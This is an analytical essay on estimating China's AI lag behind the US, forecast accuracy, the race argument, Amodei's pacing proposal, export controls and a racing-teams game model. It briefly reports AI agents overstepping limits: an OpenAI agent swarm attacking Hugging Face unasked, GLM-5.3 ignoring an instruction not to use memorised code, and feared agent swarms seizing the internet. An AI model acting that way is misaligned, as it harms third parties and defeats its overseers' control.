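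Satellite photographs settled the question. In August 1960 the United States recovered the first film from a Corona spy satellite, and by the summer of 1961 it had photographed most of the areas where analysts suspected launch sites. The R-7 was so large that it had to travel by rail, so analysts looked along the railway lines, and they found only a few sites. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States, also reported that the missile programme was much smaller than Khrushchev claimed.

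The U-2 pictures had not ruled out hidden missiles, but the satellites covered so much territory that finding none was strong evidence against them. Open-weight models allow a similar check on Chinese AI. When a developer claims to have matched the best American models, evaluators can download the model and test the claim within weeks.

No such check exists for secret models, because a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show how good the model inside is. Anyone who infers from the number of chips China owns that it has a secret model is assuming, much as the Air Force did in 1957, that a rival has built what it could build.

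Intelligence agencies overestimated the Soviet missile programme during the missile gap period, but about ten years earlier they had underestimated the Soviet atomic bomb programme. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the first Soviet test took place the next month.

According to Minval Politika, the *Foreign Policy* article argues that Washington makes a different mistake by measuring the quality of the best models when Beijing cares more about how widely people use AI. A Chinese plan from August 2025 aims for 70% uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030, though it is unclear how officials will measure this. Even an accurate estimate of how far Chinese models lag could fail to show whether such a plan is working.

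### The surprise of DeepSeek R1

The United States needed spy satellites to correct its estimate of Soviet missiles, but most of the evidence that could have prepared it for DeepSeek's R1 was public. DeepSeek published its reinforcement learning method in February 2024 and previewed its reasoning model in November. In December it released V3 and put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, and Nvidia's shares fell by 17% a week later. Investors were surprised because few had paid attention to the work DeepSeek had already made public.

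An attentive forecaster could still have been wrong about the date. Chinese developers had taken 14 months to pass GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. With the same delay, they would have matched OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, in November 2025. But DeepSeek released R1, with reported scores close to o1's, only four months after o1 was announced.

Many commentators then made the opposite mistake, concluding from one fast imitation of a known type of model that China had caught up. American developers widened their lead again later that year.

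Qian thinks many Americans are "still living in the DeepSeek shock", so when tests show that China is behind, they wonder whether the tests have missed something. Qian also finds it odd that people keep describing China as catching up when evaluations consistently put it behind, but a country can be behind and still be gaining.

### Scoring forecasts of Chinese AI

The table below compares past claims with later evidence. Unless otherwise noted, the evidence comes from Epoch's index, on which China's lag ranged from 4 to 14 months between 2023 and the end of 2025.

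| Date | Claim | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Joe Tsai, chairman of Alibaba: China is about two years behind | The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024 | Underestimated China |
| May 2024 | Eric Schmidt, former head of Google: the United States is two or three years ahead | The same | Underestimated China |
| January 2025 | Many commentators: China has caught up | The lag never fell below four months that year | Overestimated China |
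| June 2025 | Jeffrey Kessler: Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips this year | Epoch's later estimate is 800,000 | Underestimated China |
| Before June 2026 | Western analysts' consensus, in Chen: at least six months behind | CAISI put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall, and four at hacking | About right overall |
| Spring 2026 | Council on Foreign Relations: the gap might be widening | The American lead fell from eight points in May to five in August | Underestimated China so far |
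| June 2026 | Five Eyes agencies, in NSA: months, not years | The agencies set no threshold | Can't be scored |
| July 2026 | Axios: the American lead is gone | Kimi K3 was four to six months behind | Overestimated China |
| July 2026 | scaling01: China will match Mythos Preview around 7 March 2027 | GLM-5.3 came close on one hacking test in August | Open |
| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware: the gap could grow to nine months without distillation | None yet | Open |

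In July 2026 DW described an even larger past gap, writing that China had gone from being "up to five years behind" to just a few months. DW doesn't say who estimated five years or when, so this retrospective claim can't be scored as a forecast. It is also implausible for language models. A five-year lag when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 would have put China at the level of late 2017, before OpenAI had released its first GPT model, but Chinese laboratories were already training large language models by 2022.

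Tsai chairs a Chinese AI developer, so prejudice against Chinese companies is unlikely to explain his error. He may have been judging by the models of the time, when no Chinese model had yet surpassed GPT-4. He also blamed the lag on American chip restrictions, and a long lag made that complaint stronger.

The Council on Foreign Relations wrote only that the gap might be widening, so the later narrowing counts less against its assessment. Bloomberg Intelligence's percentage gap, reported in The Straits Times, also shrank between May and October. That measure exaggerates the change, but Epoch's scores also show the gap narrowing.

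Axios had some reason to think the American lead was gone, but it was wrong to make a claim about overall capability from a few good results. Chen reported that Kimi K3 came second in the world on one independent ranking, by the testing company Vals AI, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Whether a Chinese model has matched Mythos Preview

The forecast about Claude Mythos Preview shows why it helps to agree on a test in advance. The analyst scaling01's 90% range implies about a 5% chance that a Chinese model reaches Mythos Preview's overall level before late December 2026, and a 95% chance by mid-June 2027. But Fasano and colleagues had already written in September 2026 that models with similar abilities to build attacks "have now arrived". Their statement was about hacking rather than the general capability scaling01 was forecasting, so GLM-5.3 could justify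 it without settling the forecast.

The evidence that the two models are equally capable at hacking is good but limited. They did about equally well on ExploitBench, but memorization may have helped GLM-5.3 on some tests. In separate tests, Irregular told the model not to output code from memory, but Help Net Security reports that it repeatedly output such code anyway and used it to reach correct answers.

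However, memory can't be the whole explanation, because a model can't memorise flaws that nobody has published. Kumari describes a session in which GLM-5.3, working with Anthropic's researchers, found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer.

On general capability, the highest Chinese score in Epoch's September data was Kimi K3's 157.3, compared with the 161 that scaling01 estimated for Mythos Preview. Epoch scored Kimi K3 1.8 points higher than the preliminary figure in scaling01's forecast, a gain that takes about seven weeks at Moonshot's rate of progress. If the whole Chinese trend line was too low by that amount, the expected date for a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview moves from early March 2027 to mid-January. Mythos Preview's score is uncertain by more than 1.8 points, with a range from 158 to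 166. A Chinese model that scored 159 would be within that range but below the central estimate, so people could disagree about whether it had matched Mythos Preview.

### Whether the errors lean one way

Of the six claims in the table that were clearly wrong or have been wrong so far, four underestimated China and two overestimated it. If each error were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen 69% of the time, so the split is no evidence of a general bias. Tsai and Schmidt spoke within about a month of each other and had much the same evidence, so their errors should perhaps count as one.

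People tended to underestimate China's AI capability when China had gone a long time without a striking release, and to overestimate it within days of one. Claims that the gap had closed appeared almost immediately after the releases of R1 and Kimi K3. A forecaster who wanted to avoid both errors could have started from the average lag and changed it only a little after each new model. In January 2025, that would have meant expecting a lag of more than four months but much less than two years.

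The choice of claims could easily have produced this pattern. People remember bold forecasts that failed, and reporters seldom write about accurate ones. Reuters mentioned the six-month consensus only because GLM-5.2 seemed to have overturned it. Accurate forecasts are therefore probably missing from the table, and forecasters as a group may have done better than it suggests.

The result also depends on the index. On Artificial Analysis' index, Kimi K3 was less than two months behind when it came out, so by that measure the claim that the American lead had gone would be almost correct. A fair test would require choosing the publications, period and index first, then recording every forecast that appeared. Each forecast would also need a threshold. For Mythos Preview, the threshold could be met when a Chinese model first has a central score on Epoch's index at least as high as Mythos Preview's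 in the same edition.

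## How the estimates are used in arguments about an AI race

Some people conclude from China's lag of about six months that the United States can safely slow its AI development, while others think the lag is too short for that. The second group usually makes the "race argument" that if America slows down and China doesn't, an authoritarian government will end up with the most powerful technology in history. 80,000 Hours points out that the White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race".

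### The argument, premise by premise

The race argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. China is close behind the United States.
2. China will not slow down, even if the United States does.
3. Whichever country leads in AI will gain a decisive advantage over the other.
4. Therefore, slowing down is more dangerous than going fast.

| Step | What the estimates contribute | What they leave open |
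|---|---|---|
| China is close | A lag of about four to eight months for released models | Unreleased models, and which abilities matter |
| China won't slow down | Its past rate of progress | What Chinese leaders intend, and how much Chinese progress depends on American progress |
| The leader gains a decisive advantage | Nothing | How large the advantage would be and how long it would last |
| Slowing down is worse | A rough limit on how long America could slow down before China overtook it | How likely and how harmful an AI disaster would be |

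The third premise is usually the least supported, even though it most needs support. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model would lead to military domination and why manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics would stop mattering.

Supporters of the premise often compare AI to nuclear weapons. RealClearPolicy's *The AI Arms Race* (2026) claims that "because America got the bomb first, we won World War II". But Germany had surrendered before the first atomic test. The United States was then the only country with the bomb for four years, a much longer lead than any recent estimate gives it in AI, and the Soviet Union still took control of eastern Europe.

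The premise is more plausible if AI systems soon do most of the work of building their successors. A lead of a few months could then grow quickly, because the better model would also be better at AI research. Benchmark scores can't show whether this will happen.

Even if all three premises are true, whether the conclusion follows depends on how two risks compare. Suppose an AI disaster would be five times as bad as Chinese dominance, and going fast raises the chance of a disaster by two percentage points. Slowing down is then better unless it raises the chance of Chinese dominance by more than ten points. Of these numbers, the length of the lag helps estimate only the increase in the chance of Chinese dominance.

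### Reactions to Kimi K3

The day after Kimi K3's release, David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's former "AI czar" who still co-chaired his council of science advisers, called it "concerning" that the Chinese model had come first in a ranking of web page design and was at or near the frontier on other tests. He wrote that America was hindering itself with bans on new data centres and plans for federal agencies to approve models in advance, and added, "This is how you lose the AI race." Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) suggests that he was answering Anthropic, which five weeks earlier had proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests.

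In June, Sacks had used a larger gap to support the same policy. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," he said, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. "So really, every month counts." A lead of six to nine months and one close to zero could both justify avoiding delay. But if Sacks would oppose approval rules however large the lead, the estimates are not his reason for opposing them. To show that they are, he would have to name a lead at which he would accept such rules.

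A week after Kimi K3's release, UK AISI and CAISI found it well behind American models at hacking, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited their assessment as proof of American leadership. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) described the result as a challenge to Washington's growing anxiety. Within days, two of Trump's allies had used the same Chinese model to argue opposite positions, one that America was in danger of losing its lead and the other that its lead was secure. Both claims could be true, since Kimi K3 was much better at web design than at hacking.

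Sacks replied to a post by Lutnick about a CAISI report by arguing, as usual, for light regulation. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Marcus answered that China was closing the gap, but not because America regulated AI too much. The timing supports Marcus. Trump's executive order in June set up a framework for sharing advanced models with the government, but the framework was voluntary and only weeks old when Kimi K3 came out. Anthropic's proposal was not law, so neither can have held American models back much.

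Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the US lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". He asked how tightly Washington should control access to American frontier models, whether it should restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how it could get the rest of the world to adopt American AI. His newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*, belongs to Alibaba, one of the companies whose new models prompted the article.

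A small gap also doesn't settle whether to restrict open-weight models. According to an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google, signed a letter arguing that "premature restrictions" on such models would hand the field to China. Anthropic did not sign. Someone who wanted to keep Chinese models out of American companies could just as easily cite Kimi K3 as a reason for restrictions.

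*What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), by the British think tank Chatham House, advises the UK not to copy any American ban, because a ban would most hurt firms that can't afford the large American laboratories' fees. It adds that Washington and Beijing both focus on who is allowed to have AI models rather than on what the models do.

### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted part of the race argument in September 2026 but rejected its conclusion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for slower improvement in AI capabilities because AI was speeding up its own development and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network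 of hijacked computers.

Pacing, as he uses the word, doesn't mean halting training. It means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it. He proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
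3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

In a passage quoted by Qian, Amodei wrote of the second step that "pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead that US companies have". If those companies slow down by more than their lead over China, he argues, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead, so he wants to keep the lead "as large as possible". According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he supports restricting sales to China of advanced chips and the machines to make them, along with better protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation.

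If China keeps its pace, the estimated lag is the total delay American companies can accept before China catches up. Suppose the frontier gains 14 points a year on Epoch's index and China is seven points, or six months, behind. If American companies halve their speed and China keeps gaining 14 points a year, China catches up after one year. By then American models are six months behind where they would otherwise have been. With a milder slowdown, China would take longer to catch up, but the total delay would still be six months.

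Amodei thinks "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. On these assumptions, a six-month lead is too short to provide that much time. A delay of a year or two would require a larger lead, an agreement with China, or China slowing down when America does.

### Whether China would slow down too

The last of these possibilities may be realistic. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the American advantage in computing power alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute thinks distillation lets China close about half of that gap, which leaves a lag close to the one Epoch measures. Chinese laboratories also learn from published methods and buy training material more cheaply once it is a few months old.

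If American progress halved and this slowed Chinese progress by a quarter, China would need two years to close a seven-point gap, and the slowdown would gain a full year. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also argues that a US slowdown would slow China.

The 13 months are only a rough figure, and new defences against distillation make the case for slowing down less certain. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If that lasts, Chinese laboratories have already lost much of what they gained from American models, and an American slowdown would take little more away from them. The lead should then grow because of the defences, so adding their full effect to the full effect of a slowdown would count part of the benefit twice.

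Other writers argue that America's lead in computing power leaves room for safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American computing power at about ten times China's, a lead worth one or two years. If safety rules used up 5% of the American companies' computing power, the advantage would still be 9.5 times. This is a good argument about testing and paperwork, but it doesn't apply to a deliberate slowdown, which could use up much more of the lead. The estimate of one or two years is also longer than the lag that Epoch and CAISI have measured.

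### The replies to Amodei

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to let evaluators into his company too. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump refused, telling reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to The Korea Times. He said the United States was ahead and stressed that it was important to stay there, Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*.

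Leavy (2026) agreed with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, instead called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers" and to preserve American hegemony. The export controls and the aim of the largest possible lead give this reading some basis, whatever Amodei's motives.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position could gain from a rule that slows everyone down. This is a reason to let someone else set the rules, but it is not evidence about whether China would overtake the United States.

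People in Washington told Qian that stricter controls would put America further ahead and so make it more comfortable with pacing. When she asked, "How far ahead is far ahead?", nobody had a clear answer. She objects that without one, the country can always postpone regulation until the lead is larger.

Supporters of pacing can also be inconsistent. In *America First*, mtslive observes that the need for a global agreement depends on the idea that China might otherwise overtake the United States, and that some of the people who say this could happen also make claims about Chinese progress that suggest the opposite.

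In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a policy on pacing, and speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. Amodei still considered a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states "must not" build powerful AI first.

### The gap in the export-control debate

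Both sides of the debate about selling advanced chips to China can use either a small gap or a large one.

| | For tighter controls | Against them |
|---|---|---|
| The gap is small | The controls are urgent | The controls have failed |
| The gap is large | The controls are working | The United States can afford to sell |

Anthropic has argued for export controls both when the American lead looked small and when it looked large. After DeepSeek released R1, Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's models made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago", in an essay quoted in his February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. A later Anthropic paper with two scenarios for 2028 started from the substantial American lead in computing power and argued against squandering it. The two positions are compatible if the controls are keeping open a gap that would otherwise close, but in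 that case neither a small gap nor a large one is evidence against the controls.

Amodei has also used China to defend regulation. When critics said that SB 53, a Californian transparency law, would slow the industry and let China take the lead, he replied in a statement published by Anthropic that the real danger was selling American chips for Chinese data centres. RealClearPolicy attacks him for opposing Trump's decision to allow some of these sales.

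The size of the gap can't settle this debate, because the question is how large it would be without the controls. Evidence about the role of chips is more useful. A participant in the CFR interview argues that Washington can't fully stop distillation, so it should cut Chinese laboratories off from American computing power, which they need for the rest of their training. Moonshot reportedly expects that its releases would take much longer without chips abroad, which supports this argument. Defenders of chip sales reply that the controls push Chinese companies towards Huawei and deprive American firms of a market. That reply depends partly on how many chips Huawei can make, which is disputed.

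### A model of racing teams

The race argument also assumes that a country should hurry if it knows a rival is close. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, then linked to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses game theory to study how this affects the danger when teams compete to build the first transformative AI.

Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, because precautions slow a team down. The probability of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e to a losing team, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, a team finds losing to a safe rival as bad as a disaster.

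Suppose that the leader's capability is 0.8, the follower's is 0.5 and enmity is 0.5. Both teams know these numbers.

- The gap is 0.3, so if the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only with safety below s − 0.3.
- Winning that way would be worth almost s − 0.3 to the follower.
- Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × s to the follower.
- The follower therefore holds back as long as 0.5s is at least s − 0.3, which means that s is at most 0.6.
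- The leader chooses 0.6, the most safety it can afford, and the risk of disaster is 40%.

In general, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the gap in the example were 0.1, the leader would choose a safety level of only 0.2, and the risk would be 80%. With a gap of 0.5 or more, the leader could be completely safe and still win.

Armstrong and colleagues find that having more teams, or more enmity between them, can increase the danger. To their surprise, they also find that the danger increases as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own.

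For example, suppose that two teams have complete enmity and that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If neither team knows where it stands, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk is 50%. If both capabilities are public, the leader can choose a safety level only as high as its lead, which averages one third, so the risk averages 67%. Publishing the capabilities lowers the risk only when the lead is larger than 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time.

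The United States already has estimates of China's AI capability, and the practical danger is that they are wrong. To extend the first example to this case, suppose the true gap is still 0.3 but the leader may misjudge it. The follower knows the true gap and sees how much safety the leader has chosen.

| Gap the leader believes in | Leader's safety | Winner | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Leader | 60% |
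| 0.3 (correct) | 0.6 | Leader | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | Follower | Just over 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | Follower | Just over 30% |

A leader that underestimates its lead cuts more corners than it needs to. If it slightly overestimates its lead, the follower has an incentive to cut corners and overtake it. If it greatly overestimates its lead, a disaster is less likely than with a correct estimate, but it loses the race. Once the race has begun, accurate estimates therefore protect the leader's position and usually reduce the danger.

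Emery-Xu, Park and Trager made the model more realistic in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). In their version, the better-performing team is more likely to win but isn't certain to. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of victory, and they find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Learning each other's capabilities leads teams to compete harder and take more risks if they are close, but gives them less reason to if they are far apart.

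In both models, an accurate estimate lowers the danger if it reveals a wide gap or corrects an exaggerated fear of being overtaken, but raises it if two hostile teams learn from it that they are nearly level.

Whether six months is a wide gap depends on how long it would take to make AI safe. In the first model, full safety uses up one unit of capability. If the safety work would take one or two years, as Amodei's hope for extra time might suggest, a six-month lead is a gap of only 0.25 to 0.5 of a unit. If it would take three months, the same lead is more than enough. These figures shouldn't be taken literally, but the length of the lag can't justify either speed or caution without an estimate of how long the safety work would take.

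The model also raises a problem for anyone who treats each country as a single team, because it gives the most weight to the gap between the leader and its nearest rival, which can be in the same country. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so each of those two companies was under more immediate pressure from the other than from Moonshot. Amodei's second step, coordination among companies in democracies, would reduce that pressure whatever China did.

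### Critics of the race framing

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge distinguished three dangers. The language of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it encourages developers to cut corners and makes cooperation look naive. A real race would make those pressures stronger and could lead to conflict. Victory could give the winner too much power.

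In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China was trying to win a race to superintelligence, and that Americans who insisted it was could lead it to try.

Some of the people who argue that the US is in an AI race with China have a commercial interest in the argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang of Scale AI bought the day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, which read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation. Both men stood to gain from government support or lighter rules. That explains why people would repeat such claims whether the gap between American and Chinese AI was widening or narrowing,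 though it doesn't make the claims false.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* objects to the zero-sum view of the AI race, in which the first country to build something like artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work, wins everything. It attributes American export controls partly to the belief that governing computing power is the way to govern AI.

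### What Chinese leaders appear to want

There is little direct evidence about what Chinese leaders intend, and what exists is conflicting. Astral Codex Ten describes China's strategy as "fast following", which means accepting a lag in models for about ten years while catching up in chip production and using its strength in manufacturing to put AI into robots, drones and factories. On this account, Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, or they would be more worried about trailing by a year or two.

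Official plans partly fit this, since the targets Beijing published in August 2025 were for the use of AI agents and smart devices rather than AGI. The apparent lack of worry among China's leaders is weaker evidence, because a country short of chips has little choice about being behind, and its leaders might sound relaxed whatever they believed.

Chinese companies are more openly ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that AGI was his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke in 2025 of going beyond AGI to superintelligence. According to The Korea Times, China's top leaders have called for faster development and technological self-reliance while also stressing the need to control the risks. Those calls, like the government's 2030 goal, are consistent with a race, but also with an ordinary industrial policy.

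Supporters of the race argument can reply that caution requires assuming the worst. Intentions are hard to observe and can change faster than a country can build data centres. If Chinese leaders decided to race after seeing an American breakthrough, they might not need long, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. Planners waste money and take unnecessary risks if they wrongly assume that China is racing, but they could lose an advantage for good if they wrongly assume that it isn't.

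This is a reasonable argument for watching Chinese chip purchases and protecting American models from theft. It is a much weaker argument for developing AI as fast as possible, because the same caution applies to the risk of building AI that nobody can control. Acting on the assumption can also make it true, since a cautious planner in Beijing who reads a White House plan called "Winning the Race" has better evidence of American intentions than Americans have of China's.

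### Verification, shared tests and the US-China dialogue

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter stating that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (reprinted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

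In the first model, such tools could leave both teams better off. In the example with a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the outcome is worth 0.6 to the leader and 0.3 to the follower. If both teams chose full safety, the leader would still win, but the outcome would be worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the follower. The follower could then cheat, win with a safety just under 0.7, and get almost 0.7 instead of 0.5. An agreement would therefore hold only if each side could check the other's precautions. Both sides would also have to care about something besides winning. With complete enmity, the follower gets nothing from a safe American victory, so it has no reason to agree.

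If the United States and China shared only their test scores, they might discover that they were closer in capability than they thought and race harder. Evidence that a rival is taking safety seriously, by contrast, gives each side less reason to neglect its own precautions. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Neither government seems likely to admit the other's inspectors to its best laboratories soon.

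Axios reported that after Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The next exchange was due by November. That month Amodei welcomed the incident hotline, while still arguing that the United States should pursue coordination with China and keep its export controls.

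A hotline could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. If a swarm of Chinese agents broke into American computers the way OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing could report that nobody had ordered the break-in. American officials would still have to decide whether to believe the report. That decision would be easier if China had already reported incidents that made it look bad.

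Shared testing would be a larger step. UK AISI and CAISI already test models together, and a Chinese institute could run an agreed set of tests alongside them. The three could begin with open-weight models, which each could run on its own computers without revealing secrets. If they got the same scores, neither the US nor China could easily dismiss the result as the other's propaganda. Hacking tests would be harder to share than tests of whether a model obeys its instructions, because an attacker could learn from good hacking tasks. Unless both countries submitted their unreleased models, each could still suspect the other of holding back something better.
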